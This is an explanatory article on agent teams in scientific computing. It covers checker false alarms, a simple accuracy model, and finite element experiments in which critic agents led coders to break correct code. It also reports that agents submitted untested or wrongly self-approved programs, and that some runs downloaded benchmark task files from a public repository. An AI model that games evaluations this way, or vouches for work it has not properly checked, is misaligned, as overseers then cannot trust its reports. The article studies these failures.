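# Reliability of language-model agent teams in scientific computing, and what happens when the checking agent is wrong

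## How agent teams carry out a scientific computation, and how a checker can fail

Scientific computing means using programs to solve equations that describe physical behavior, such as how a bridge bends under load or how heat spreads through an engine. Language models, which are neural networks that generate text and code, now write many of these programs, and researchers often set several models to work on one computation as a team. One plans, another writes the code, another runs it, and one or more check the others' work for mistakes.

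The reliability of such a team depends a good deal on the checker. A checker that finds real mistakes improves the result. But the checker is usually a language model too, and it can flag correct work as faulty, approve a wrong result, or propose a correction that breaks something.

### The parts of a team

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It requests the use of a tool, such as running a program or opening a file, then receives the result and uses it to produce the next request. The model itself only takes in text and produces more text. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, does the rest. According to *Agent harnesses*, documentation from the software company Modular, the harness keeps the state of the conversation, provides the tools, carries out approved actions, returns the results, and determines whether to prompt the model again or stop. Some behavior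 that looks like the agent's own, such as giving up after four attempts, may therefore be a setting in the harness.

An orchestrator agent divides the task, assigns the parts and decides what to do with the replies. A specialist agent has one assigned role, such as writing code or reviewing it. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe this as a hub-and-spoke layout and note that specialists generally do not see the full task, so a code reviewer may never have received the user's original words. They also warn that an agent typically accepts flawed input from another agent as sound, which passes early errors on to later agents. They present this as a failure to look for and do not estimate how often it happens.

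*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of scientific agents, describes the usual cycle, in which a planner splits the problem, tools produce intermediate results, and a verifier examines them. The cycle repeats until the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the team stops with that answer, and if it rejects a right one, the team goes on changing it.

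### One request, from question to answer

Suppose an engineer asks how hot the middle of a one-metre aluminium rod will be after ten minutes if the whole rod starts at 20 °C, a heater keeps its left end at 100 °C and a cooling block keeps its right end at 20 °C. The answer is about 32 °C. *AutoNumerics* (Du, Sun and Yang, 2026) describes an agent team for problems of this kind, built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Its 24 test problems include heat flow in one dimension, so the rod problem can go through its pipeline almost unchanged.

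A central dispatcher coordinates the agents. The Formulator receives the engineer's sentences and returns a specification: the equation, the starting temperature, the conditions at the two ends and the physical constants. For the rod the equation is

∂T/∂t = κ ∂²T/∂x²

where T is temperature, t is time, x is position along the rod, and κ is the thermal diffusivity, a property of the metal that sets how fast heat spreads. For aluminium κ is about 10⁻⁴ square metres per second. The later stages build on this specification, so a wrong constant here becomes everybody's wrong constant.

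The Planner takes the specification and proposes ten numerical schemes. A scheme replaces the continuous rod with a row of points and continuous time with short steps. The simplest one computes each point's new temperature from its old value and its two neighbours:

new Tᵢ = Tᵢ + (κΔt/Δx²)(Tᵢ₊₁ − 2Tᵢ + Tᵢ₋₁)

Here Δx is the distance between points and Δt is the time step. The scheme is stable only if κΔt/Δx² is at most one half. With points one centimetre apart, the time step can be up to half a second; with longer steps, the computed temperatures oscillate and grow without limit. The Planner is supposed to avoid such configurations, among its other tasks. A Feature Agent then extracts the numerical properties of the problem and the candidates, and a Selector scores the ten plans and passes the best five to the Coder. For the one-dimensional heat problem, the team settled on finite elements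 (which treat the rod as a chain of short pieces) with Crank–Nicolson time-stepping, which has no such stability limit.

The Coder receives a plan and returns a program, which runs first on a coarse grid, where mistakes waste little computation. If the program crashes, the Critic repairs logical faults such as syntax errors or mismatched array shapes. Once the program runs, it moves to the fine grid, where the system treats any failure as a stability problem and adjusts the time step. This is a sensible default, but it gives the wrong fix for a programming error that appears only on the fine grid. After four failed attempts on the coarse grid, or six on the fine one, the system discards the code and the Coder starts again. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), a review, describes other agents that also work from coarse to fine, shortlisting schemes, writing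 them, and testing them at increasing resolution before the final selection.

The team then checks the numbers. If an exact solution exists, the team computes the relative error against it. For the one-dimensional heat problem, the error was 3.21 × 10⁻⁷, and the first successful evaluation came 97 seconds after the start. If no exact solution exists, the team computes the residual by putting the computed temperatures back into the equation and measuring how far the two sides disagree. These results can overturn the Selector's ranking of schemes. In a worked example about a pattern drifting across a plane, the scheme the Selector had scored highest, at 90, performed worse than one scored at 80 when the team ran both, and the scheme scored at 85 diverged.

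If a checker finds a fault, it reports the fault, and the code is revised and run again. The new version also needs checking, but doesn't always get it. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of finite element programs, sorted failed submissions by what had gone wrong with the agent's own testing. In 15 cases, or 6%, the agent had changed the program after testing it and submitted the new version without testing it again.

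The team in *PDE-Agent* (2025) divides the work differently. A Planner breaks up the request, a Parser extracts the rod's length and end conditions, a Solver configures a neural network to solve the problem, and an Executor calls the tools. The Orchestrator then assembles the answer from the Executor's results and the engineer's original request. Because it has the original request, it has at least a chance to catch an answer to the wrong question.

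### Verification and validation

People who build simulations distinguish verification from validation. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines verification as determining how far a simulation complies with its requirements and specifications, and validation as determining how accurately it represents the real world for its intended uses. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) quotes a shorter version from the engineer Patrick Roache: "Verification deals with mathematics; validation deals with physics."

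For the rod, verification means checking whether the program solves the heat equation accurately. Roy's encyclopedia article *Verification* uses this same equation to explain the most rigorous test of a code. The simple scheme above is first-order accurate in time and second-order accurate in space, so its error shrinks in proportion to Δt and to Δx². If the spacing is halved and the time step quartered, the error should fall by a factor of about four. If the error only halves, the program probably contains a mistake, even if its curves look smooth. Roy calls this code verification and distinguishes it from solution verification, which estimates the numerical error of one particular run. Both are needed because a correct program still gives a poor answer on too coarse a grid.

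Validation requires comparing the solution with temperatures measured in a real rod. The equation above has no term for heat lost through the sides, so if the engineer's rod is uninsulated in a draughty workshop, even a flawless solution will predict temperatures that are too high.

NASA (2026), in the handbook that accompanies the standard, advises verifying a model before comparing it with experiment. Otherwise, people may blame a mismatch on the model's design when the cause is a coding error. Oberkampf and colleagues add that several errors can cancel one another and make a solution look validated.

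In an agent team, the same wrong number can enter at different points, and where it enters affects which checks can find it. Suppose the program uses a diffusivity ten times too small. If the Coder mistyped it, the program departs from its specification, and careful verification will find the error. If the Formulator put it in the specification, the program matches the specification and passes every mathematical test. Only a table of material properties or a measurement will expose the error. A residual check covers even less, because in the formula that Du and colleagues give, it tests only the equation. A program that returned 20 °C everywhere at all times would satisfy the heat equation exactly, even with the heater on.

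Studies of agents often use "verification" for any check, including one model's reading of another model's code, which is a much weaker check than a grid refinement test. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, note that self-critique does not by itself guarantee an independent check of a claim.

### What a check can get right and wrong

A silent error, in which a program runs normally but gives a plausible wrong result, is harder to detect than a crash. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), an article on physics teaching, contrasts a standard software library, whose faults millions of users would have exposed, with a simulation that a model wrote for one occasion. Nobody else has run that simulation, so someone has to check it from scratch.

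A check of the rod can end in four ways. If the program returns the correct temperature, 32 °C, and the checker approves it, that is a correct approval. If the checker instead averages the temperatures of the two ends and reports that the middle should be at 60 °C, that is a false alarm. It is a fairly convincing one, because the middle does settle at 60 °C after an hour or two. If the diffusivity is ten times too small, the program returns 20 °C, and the checker either objects, which is a caught error, or approves, which is a missed error.

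An alarm affects the result only if someone acts on it. After a caught error, the Coder may repair the work by correcting the diffusivity, or may refine the grid and get 20 °C again, which is a failed repair. After the false alarm, the orchestrator may dismiss the complaint and lose only some time, or the Coder may replace the ten-minute calculation with the settled state, which changes a correct answer to a wrong one, 60 °C. The useless refinement and the switch to the settled state are both mistaken corrections, meaning changes based on a wrong diagnosis or a false alarm that either fail to improve the work or make it worse.

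In the literature on automatic grading, *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) calls a missed error an over-acceptance and a false alarm an over-rejection. It argues that over-acceptance credits bad work, while over-rejection only withholds credit from good work. That seems right for a grader, but it understates the harm of false alarms in a team, where the complaint goes to an agent with permission to edit, which may then change correct work.

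### A one-round model

A little arithmetic shows when checking pays. The model that follows is an illustration and describes no particular team. Let

- a be the chance that the draft is right before the check,
- f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct drafts that the checker flags,
- h the chance that acting on a false alarm breaks the correct work,
- d the detection rate, the share of wrong drafts that the checker flags,
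- r the repair rate, the chance that acting on a caught error puts it right.

A correct draft stays correct unless the checker flags it and the revision breaks it, which happens with probability fh. A wrong draft becomes correct only if the checker flags it and the revision works, with probability dr. So

accuracy after checking = a(1 − fh) + (1 − a)dr

The example below shows what happens to 2,000 drafts from a weaker and a stronger coder when f = 0.1, h = 0.3 and d = r = 0.5. The values of f and r are close to averages that *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports for ten agents; h and d are just round numbers.

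| | a = 0.80 | a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| False alarms | 160 | 190 |
| Correct drafts broken | 48 | 57 |
| Wrong drafts | 400 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 200 | 50 |
| Errors repaired | 100 | 25 |
| Correct after checking | 1,652 | 1,868 |
| Accuracy after checking | 0.826 | 0.934 |

The same checker raises the weaker coder's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.826 and lowers the stronger coder's from 0.95 to 0.934. Nothing about the checker has changed. The stronger coder just leaves it fewer errors to find and more correct work to disturb. Gains and losses balance where afh = (1 − a)dr, that is, at

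a = dr / (dr + fh) = 0.25 / 0.28 ≈ 0.89

Either halving the false-alarm rate or doubling the repair rate, so that every caught error gets fixed, would move this break-even point to about 0.94.

False alarms make up 160 of 360 alarms (44%) for the weaker coder and 190 of 240 (79%) for the stronger one. This share is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate f, which is 10% in both columns. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), a study of reviewers in mathematics, defines f as the fraction of correct answers that the reviewer wrongly flags. An orchestrator that receives an alarm needs the share of alarms that are false, because that is the chance that the alarm is wrong.

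Acting on alarms helps the orchestrator on average when the share of true alarms exceeds h / (h + r), which is 37.5% with these values. The share is 56% for the weaker coder's alarms, which is above the threshold, and 21% for the stronger coder's, which is below it. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) derives the same condition for retrying a question. Its measured threshold was much higher, at 85.9%, because retries seldom corrected a wrong answer and often spoiled a right one.

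*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) proposed separating the ability to keep right answers from the ability to fix wrong ones in models that revise their own answers. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses an equivalent pair of rates and notes that Liu and Meng (2026) also arrived at them independently. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote down the same recurrence and followed it over many rounds. With the numbers above, their result implies that repeated checking brings both coders to an accuracy of 0.89 wherever they started, so the weaker coder improves and the stronger one gets worse.

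Yang and colleagues' curves fitted five rounds of revision well across eight models and eight sets of questions. But their models revised by answering the question again without outside feedback, and a team that can run a convergence test has better evidence. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) did find the predicted damage when models judged their own answers. Over several iterations, the models introduced more errors than they corrected.

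*TeamBench* (2026), which compares single agents with teams, offers a partial test on agents with separate roles. On the tasks where a single agent scored highest, the checking agent's edits lowered the score by about 10 points, which is roughly consistent with the model. On the tasks where a single agent scored lowest, the full team gained 15.7 points, but this isn't evidence that the checker helped, because the gain came from the planner's guidance, which outweighed the checker's errors. Sorting tasks by the single agent's score may also exaggerate both differences, since an unusually high or low score tends to move back toward the average on a second run.

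The model assumes one round, fixed rates, and an orchestrator that acts on every alarm. The assumption of fixed rates is probably the weakest. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detecting, locating and correcting an error, which supports keeping d and r separate, and it hypothesizes that stronger models make deeper errors that resist correction. If so, d or r would fall as a rises, and checking would start to do harm at an accuracy below 0.89. A checker built on the same language model as the coder may also share its blind spots, so that d is lowest for the errors the coder tends to make. The model also leaves out cost and counts all wrong answers equally, so a rod temperature that is off by one degree counts the same as one that is off by forty. An orchestrator that could tell sound complaints from bad ones and act only on the sound ones would reduce the damage without any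 change to the checker.

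## Finite element analysis with a coder, an executor and critics

Engineers use finite element analysis to work out how a solid part deforms and where the stress in it is highest. The program divides the part into many small pieces, called elements, and assumes the material moves in some simple way inside each one. It then solves a large system of equations for the movement of the elements' corners, so that the forces between neighbours balance. The engineer supplies the shape, the stiffness of the material and the boundary conditions, which specify what happens at the edges, such as a clamp holding one edge still. A wrong boundary condition rarely crashes the program, which instead solves a different problem and usually draws a smooth picture of the answer.

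The one-round model above predicts that the same critic will help a weak coder and harm a strong one. In *Optimizing Collaboration of LLM based Agents for Finite Element Analysis*, Tian and Zhang (2024) ran teams with and without critics on the same problems, with enough repeated runs to show some evidence of both effects.

### The plate problems and where they came from

The four tasks come from *MechAgents* (Ni and Buehler, 2023), an earlier demonstration of agent teams in mechanics. All four involve a flat square plate, one metre on each side, with its left edge fixed. The material has a Young's modulus (its stiffness) of 1 gigapascal and a Poisson's ratio of 0.3, which means that a strip stretched by 1% gets 0.3% narrower. Task 1 pulls the right edge 10 centimetres away from the left one. Task 2 instead moves the right edge 10 centimetres along its own length, which shears the plate.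 Task 3 adds a circular hole in the middle, and Task 4 is to compute the shear stress, the force per unit area with which neighbouring layers of the plate drag on each other. The agents write Python programs that use FEniCS, a free finite element library.

Ni and Buehler's agents ran on GPT-4. In their smaller team, one agent wrote the code and a second ran it and returned the output. When asked for the shear stress, the pair instead plotted the von Mises stress, which combines all the stress components into a single number used to predict when a metal will yield. The program ran without an error, so the pair ended the task, and a human had to point out the mistake. A larger team that included a planner, a scientist and a critic extracted the shear stress on its first attempt.

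The critic's contribution is clearer in a harder problem, where the agents had to find the total force on the right edge of a copper plate that has a hole in it and is stretched by 2 centimetres. The smaller team left out the hole, got a force of zero, and argued that zero was to be expected. In the larger team, the critic noticed from the code alone that the hole was missing. When a later version also gave zero force, the critic objected and listed possible causes, including that the program might not have marked the right edge properly. That was the fault, and the engineer agent fixed it.

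The critic then approved the final force, about 2.05 billion newtons, as reasonable. Ni and Buehler also count the task as solved, and the number is about right for a plate that stays elastic. But a two-dimensional program gives the force per metre of thickness, so this is an average stress of about 2 gigapascals, and copper breaks at a few hundred megapascals. A real copper plate would have yielded at a much smaller force, so in the terms used earlier, the calculation would pass verification but fail validation.

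These are single conversations, so they show that a critic can catch a silent error but give little evidence of how often it does. The larger group also gained several other roles along with the critic. Measuring what a critic adds requires repeated runs of teams that differ only in whether they include one.

### Adding a critic to a working pair

Tian and Zhang ran two series of experiments, both with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first gave each team the four-step request 40 times. The second, larger series tested seven combinations of roles on each of the four tasks 40 times, for a total of 1,120 runs of 12 turns each.

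GPT-3.5 Turbo was already a weak coder by 2024 standards, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as its shutdown date for developers, so the success rates below are out of date. Current models do far better on harder finite element problems, where *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* obtained its best scores with a separate tester. The old experiments are still useful for showing how the teams failed, because the logs record the checkers' complaints and what the coder did next.

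In the first series, the coder was called "Engineer" and the critic "Expert". The critic could comment on the code but was told not to write any. The table gives the number of successes in 40 runs.

| Team | Stretching | Shearing | Shearing with a hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, executor | 39 | 39 | 0 |
| Coder, critic | 31 | 31 | 0 |
| Coder, executor, critic | 33 | 33 | 5 |
| Coder, executor, two identical critics | 36 | 33 | 5 |
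| Coder, executor, critic, contrarian critic | 30 | 31 | 5 |

Adding a critic to the coder and executor (third row versus first) lowered the successes on the simple tasks from 39 to 33 and raised those on the plate with a hole from 0 to 5. If the critic made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large, in either direction, between 5% and 6% of the time in each comparison, so neither result is firm on its own. The stretching and shearing results also come from the same conversations, so they shouldn't count as two separate confirmations. Still, the model predicts this pattern.

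The same results can be used to estimate how often this critic spoiled correct drafts. On the plate with a hole, the pair never succeeded without the critic and succeeded in 5 of 40 cases with it, a repair rate of 12.5%. If the critic repaired wrong drafts of the simple tasks at the same rate, it must have spoiled about 16% of the correct ones to reduce the successes from 39 to 33. The illustrative critic in the previous section spoiled 3%. With these rates, the break-even accuracy falls from 0.89 to about 0.44, so the critic would be worth having only on tasks that the pair fails more than half the time. This calculation applies a repair rate from one task to another and treats a whole conversation as one round of checking, so the 0.44 is only a rough guide.

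In one of the published conversations, the critic led the coder to spoil a correct setup. The coder had fixed the left edge, moved the right edge, and set no conditions on the top and bottom, as the task required. The critic said that boundary conditions for the top and bottom were missing and that the coder should add some to make the problem well-posed, meaning that it has exactly one solution. The problem was already well-posed, because in finite element analysis an edge without a stated condition is free of force by default, and the fixed left edge stops the plate from drifting. The coder nevertheless added a line that clamped the top and bottom in place.

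The new program solves the wrong problem. The centre of the plate should move 5 centimetres to the right, half as far as the right edge, but it moves less with the top and bottom clamped. The program has no syntax error, so an executor would not report a problem. Tian and Zhang report that the coder sometimes produced a correct plot, then followed such suggestions and produced an incorrect one. They suspect that the critic may have drawn on similar problems from its training, where the edges were fixed, or may have lost track of part of the request as the conversation went on, but their data don't show which.

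### The agent whose job was to disagree

An obvious way to try to reduce false alarms is to add another agent that challenges the critic. The second series included one, called Rebuttal, that was instructed to disagree.

Tian and Zhang examined the logs of 14 failed runs of Task 1, the simplest task. The Critic sent 52 messages in these runs, and 16 of its diagnoses were wrong because the Coder's initial code was correct. The Rebuttal agent endorsed 14 of those 16, so the Coder received a second message supporting the mistaken criticism.

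With so few cases, the true rate at which the Rebuttal agent endorsed wrong comments could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Still, a Coder that waited for its endorsement before acting would have gained almost nothing. Even if all the Critic's other 36 comments were sound and the Rebuttal agent endorsed every one, 14 of the 50 endorsed comments (28%) would have been wrong, compared with 31% of all the Critic's comments.

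Instructions strict enough to make the Rebuttal agent reject everything would have blocked the 16 wrong diagnoses, but also the sound ones. A dissenting agent is useful only if it objects more often to wrong diagnoses than to sound ones, which requires some way of telling them apart. The Rebuttal agent ran on the same language model as the Critic and read the same conversation, and the instruction to disagree gave it no new information about the plate.

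The exception was after an execution error, when the Rebuttal agent gave substantive advice. The second opinion may have been better in these cases because an error message points to a particular line and provides new evidence that neither reviewer could have produced by rereading the code. Another possible reason is that code that has just crashed does contain a fault, so a reviewer looking for one has something to find.

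The first series had already tried a contrarian critic, with similar results. It was told to always think differently from the first critic, but also to discuss the matter with that critic until they reached a common solution, which tends to work against the first instruction. Tian and Zhang found that this agent sometimes repeated the first critic's view and sometimes added misleading advice of its own about boundary conditions.

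### How far the logs establish the cause

If a run starts with correct code and ends in failure, the Coder must have changed the correct code. The most likely reason is the Critic's complaint, especially if it came with an endorsement. But it is easy to read too much into the count of 16 wrong diagnoses in 52 comments.

The 31% figure covers only failed runs. It leaves out successful runs, including any false alarms the Coder ignored and any approvals of correct code, so it is not the false-alarm rate *f* of the model. The 16 diagnoses may also come from a few runs in which the Critic kept repeating one objection.

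The definition of "wrong" is coarse too, because it depends on the initial code. If the Coder began with a correct program and broke it in the second draft, a Critic's accurate diagnosis of the new fault would count as wrong, which inflates the number of wrong diagnoses. If the initial program had one fault and the Critic reported a different, imaginary one, that diagnosis would not be counted, which deflates the number.

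A cleaner test would restart each run from the correct draft, once with the Critic's message and once without it, and compare the outcomes. The comparison of teams in the first series comes closest because it includes the successful runs. The drop from 39 to 33 measures the Critic's net effect, and the logs contain a plausible explanation for it. Together they are reasonable evidence that false alarms turned correct work into failures, but they don't show how often this happened.

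### Does a second critic make things worse?

Tian and Zhang conclude from the second series that a redundant critic lowers success. The team with one critic succeeded in 6 of 40 runs, and the team with two identical critics succeeded in 4 of 40. If the second critic had no effect, a gap of two or more successes would still occur about 74% of the time. To detect a real fall from 15% to 10% with reasonable confidence, the experiment would have needed nearly 700 runs of each team.

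If anything, the first series suggests the opposite. On the stretching task, teams had 36 successes with a second identical critic and 33 without it, and there was no difference on the other two tasks. Among teams without an executor, the second critic's presence was associated with 36 successes instead of 31 on stretching and 32 instead of 31 on shearing. These gaps are also small enough to be chance. Together, the two series support only the weaker claim that a second identical critic did not reliably help.

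This is unsurprising, because Tian and Zhang observed that the second critic often mirrored the first without adding anything. In one conversation, the first critic read a program that moved the right edge by 0.1 metres horizontally and 0 vertically. It reported a possible error and recommended the same displacements the program already used. The second critic called this a valid point and repeated the recommendation. Agreement between two such critics is hardly more informative than one critic's opinion, and the same would be true of a majority vote among several copies that had all read the same text.

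Redundant critics are also expensive. In a shared chat, every agent receives each message, so a second review adds its own tokens (the units of text that a provider charges for) and gives every other agent more to read. It also uses up turns. If the agents speak in strict rotation, 12 turns give a coder and an executor six attempts at the program, but a team with two additional reviewers gets only three. A redundant critic could therefore lower success on a hard task without giving bad advice. It would be worth testing this by giving each team the same number of drafts instead of turns.

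### Code that runs and does the wrong thing

The executor and the critic catch different errors. In one conversation from the first series, two critics in turn approved a program for the plate with a hole, calling it well structured and correct. The program crashed when the executor ran it because the function that draws a circle was undefined. The coder then imported the right module, and the program worked. In another conversation, the critic reported that the coder had fixed the same fault and the planner agreed that the code looked good, but the executor returned the same error message.

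An execution error is almost never a false alarm, because the program really did stop. This probably explains much of the pair's 39 successes out of 40. The pair did badly on the hole because the error messages showed what had failed but not how to fix it, and the coder kept trying changes that FEniCS didn't support. A critic could supply the missing knowledge, and in one run it named the correct module and wrote out the lines of code, against its instructions.

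The value of execution is clearest in the runs where the team could not execute its code. In some experiments, Tian and Zhang added a planner that chose the finite element software. It often chose Abaqus, a commercial package that the executor could not run, so the team received no error messages. A team with a planner, coder and critic but no executor succeeded in at most 5% of runs. A team with all four agents succeeded in 70% of runs on the stretching task, and in about 79% of those where the planner had picked FEniCS. The planner's version of the request also left out the sentence saying that the top and bottom edges were free to move, so the fall in success cannot be attributed to the planner alone.

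But a program can run without solving the assigned problem. In the second series, one combination of roles produced code that executed in 100% of runs but solved the task in none, so a measure that counted only crashes would have ranked it as the most reliable team in the study.

The errors on Task 2 show how such a gap can arise. Boundary-condition errors accounted for 92.4% of the failures there. The initial code was generally sound, but the agents often introduced boundary errors while repairing faults in it. On Task 1, 68.6% of the errors were code errors, which the agents generally fixed. On Tasks 3 and 4, code errors made up about 80%, and these resisted repair. The kind of error, and therefore the kind of checker that could have helped, depended strongly on the task. An executor is enough for many of the faults in Task 1. For Task 2, a checker has to compare the edges in the program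 with those in the request, and the critics got this comparison wrong.

### A stress formula that no agent caught

Task 4 produced an error of a different sort. To get from the computed movement of the plate to the stress in it, the program needs a constitutive law, a formula for how strongly the material resists being deformed. For a thin plate with no force on its faces, a situation known as plane stress, the law is

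σ = λ′ (εxx + εyy) I + 2μ ε

Here σ is the stress, ε is the strain (the relative deformation), I is the identity matrix, and λ′ and μ are two stiffness constants:

μ = E / (2(1 + ν)),  λ′ = Eν / (1 − ν²)

where E is Young's modulus and ν is Poisson's ratio. Two online tutorials for FEniCS, *Minimal example for plane elastostatics* and *Linear Elasticity*, both implement this law. They start from the three-dimensional constant λ = Eν / ((1 + ν)(1 − 2ν)) and convert it with λ′ = 2μλ / (λ + 2μ), which comes to the same thing.

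The identity matrix has no off-diagonal entries, so the first term contributes nothing to the shear stress, and σxy = 2μ εxy. For ν = 0.3, 2μ is E/1.3, or 0.769E. The agents' formula is equivalent to a coefficient of about 0.66E, which makes the shear stress about 14% lower for the same strain. None of the checking agents objected. The abstract describes the solutions as physically correct, but that doesn't fit runs with this formula.

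The error is hard to see in a plot because, for a given deformation, the wrong coefficient scales the shear stress by the same factor everywhere. The pattern stays the same and only the numbers on the colour scale change. Refining the grid doesn't reveal the error either, because the program converges smoothly to the wrong value. If an engineer used the result to size a part to bear 1.5 times the calculated shear stress, the real margin would be only about 1.29.

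Ni and Buehler's own script for the stretched plate uses the unconverted λ, which is right for plane strain, the state of a very thick body that can't expand or contract through its thickness. For ν = 0.3, this makes λ equal to 0.577E instead of 0.330E. In a plate stretched lengthwise and kept from narrowing, the pulling stress is then about 22% higher than in plane stress. The request doesn't give the plate's thickness, so a critic could reasonably have questioned the choice of plane strain and a coder could reasonably have defended it. But that choice can't explain the agents' value for the shear stress, which is wrong for both thin and thick plates because the coefficient is 2μ in either idealization.

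A small test would have exposed the error. If every point on the plate is moved sideways by 1% of its height, the plate is in uniform shear, with εxy equal to 0.005 throughout. With E at 1 gigapascal, the shear stress must be 3.85 megapascals, but the agents' formula gives about 3.3. A checker can run this test without a second opinion or any knowledge of the rest of the program, but must get a correct value for μ from outside the conversation. A checker that took the coefficient from the coder's formula would get the same wrong stress and miss the error.

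## A separate tester on harder finite element tasks

Tian and Zhang's critics commented on code but could not run it on inputs of their own. A tester writes short programs, called tests, that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the values it should produce. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (November 2026), Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune measured how well current models write such tests, studied how agents come to approve their own wrong programs, and then gave the testing to a second agent.

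Their study tests 15 models on 17 finite element tasks, with five trials per model on each task. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested models on 33 introductory tasks. The new tasks include metal that deforms permanently, rubber-like solids under large deformation, interfaces that pull apart, bending plates, and structures that move after a sudden load. A long description specifies the equations, the loading and the order of the outputs, which leaves much less room for the misunderstandings about free edges that spoiled the plate runs. Some tasks come in several versions that differ in how many ready-made helper functions the model receives. A program counts as correct only if its outputs match those of a reference program for every input in a fixed set.

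### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Hamdi and colleagues summarize repeated trials with Pass@3, which estimates the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass³, which estimates the chance that all three do.

Suppose a model succeeds in three of its five trials on a task. There are ten ways to pick three trials out of five. Each of the ten contains at least one success, because only two trials failed, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten consists entirely of successes, so Pass³ is 10%. In general, with c successes in five trials,

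Pass@3 = 1 − C(5 − c, 3) / 10,  Pass³ = C(c, 3) / 10

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three things from n. The published scores are averages over the 17 tasks.

Pass@3 is the right measure if someone can tell which of the three programs is correct. In scientific computing that is often the hard part, so Pass³ is usually the better guide to whether an engineer can rely on a single answer. The two scores can differ widely. Claude Opus 5, working as an agent that could run and revise its own code, had a Pass@3 of 96.5% and a Pass³ of 77.1%.

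### Writing code and writing tests are different skills

Before letting any agent run code, Hamdi and colleagues asked each model to write a program in a single response and, separately, to write tests. A test succeeded if it accepted the reference program and rejected every faulty program assigned to it. The models never saw the reference or the faulty programs.

| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
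|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% | 34.7% |

The two columns use different criteria, so we can compare the models' rankings but not their percentages. The rankings differ a lot between the columns. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first of 15 models at writing correct programs, but only half its tests succeeded. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs little more than half the time but ranked third at writing tests.

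A test scores zero on this criterion if it accepts a faulty program or rejects the correct one. One of the faulty programs in the 2025 benchmark computes the stiffness of a beam but swaps two constants, Iy and Iz, which describe the beam's resistance to bending in two directions. A test that uses a square beam will miss the error, because the two constants are equal and swapping them changes nothing. A test whose expected value has the constants swapped will raise a false alarm by rejecting the correct program.

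Mohammadzadeh and colleagues built their evaluation to score acceptance of correct programs and rejection of faulty ones both separately and jointly. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* gives only the joint score, so we can't tell from Fable's 49.9% whether Fable as a tester would report faults that don't exist or miss real ones. The difference matters because, in the one-round model, false alarms are what harm a strong coder's work.

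The scores for individual tasks are also oddly extreme. None of Fable's tests succeeded on any of the three plate-bending tasks. On the task about a three-dimensional solid under a sudden load, none succeeded for one version and all succeeded for another. This consistency over five trials suggests a systematic cause, such as a convention that the tests always get wrong or one faulty program that they never catch.

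### Agents that approved their own wrong programs

Hamdi and colleagues next let six of the models run and revise their code in two harnesses. SimpleAgent, which they wrote for the study, offers only two actions, running Python and submitting. OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents, also provides persistent files, a terminal, a web browser and subagents. Averaged over the six models, the share of correct programs rose from 59% with a single response to 70% in SimpleAgent and 63% in OpenHands. But results got worse for 12 of the 102 combinations of model and task in SimpleAgent, and for 18 in OpenHands.

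Some of the losses came from runs that never submitted anything. Each run was limited to two million tokens and two hours. Nine of the 510 SimpleAgent runs and 83 of the 510 OpenHands runs hit one of these limits, nearly always the token limit, and two more OpenHands runs ended without a submission. Kimi K3 solved one interface task in all five single-response trials, then hit the token limit in all five OpenHands trials on the same task.

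The scores count these runs as failures, but an engineer would at least know that they had failed. Wrong programs that the agents tested and submitted are worse, and there were 249 of them, 146 from SimpleAgent and 103 from OpenHands. Of the submitted programs, 71% were correct in SimpleAgent and 76% in OpenHands, which reverses the order of the two harnesses. This comparison may overstate OpenHands' reliability, since it probably ran out of tokens more often on tasks that it would have got wrong anyway. OpenHands also had internet access, and in some runs it downloaded files from the public repository that held the earlier benchmark's tasks.

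Hamdi and colleagues examined how the 249 wrong programs got past the agents' own checks. They read more than 20 of the records and drew up six categories of failure. Three language models then independently labelled every case, with more than one label allowed per case. Their labels matched completely on 104 cases, and a fourth model settled the other 145.

The most common weakness was a narrow choice of test cases, found in 182 submissions (73.1%). GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program for a solid under a sudden load only on a cube aligned with the axes, and the program later failed on a mesh of distorted elements. A test on an aligned cube can miss errors in how the program uses the Jacobian, the matrix that converts between such an element and a standard one. The Jacobian is diagonal in this case, so a program that uses its transpose by mistake still gives the right answer.

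Almost as often, in 175 cases (70.3%), the agent relied on properties too general to establish that the numbers were right. For the same task, GLM-5.2 checked that the stiffness matrix was symmetric, that the solid responded properly to rigid movement, and that the Jacobian of a unit cube had the right determinant. It treated these checks as confirmation of the whole formulation. Many wrong programs have these properties too, including this one, which also failed on the distorted mesh. The first two weaknesses occurred together in 137 cases.

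In 71 cases (28.5%), the tests contained the same error as the program. In one, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in a calculation of how metal hardens as it deforms, and used the same misinterpretation to work out the tests' expected results. The program passed the tests but failed four of the evaluator's five checks.

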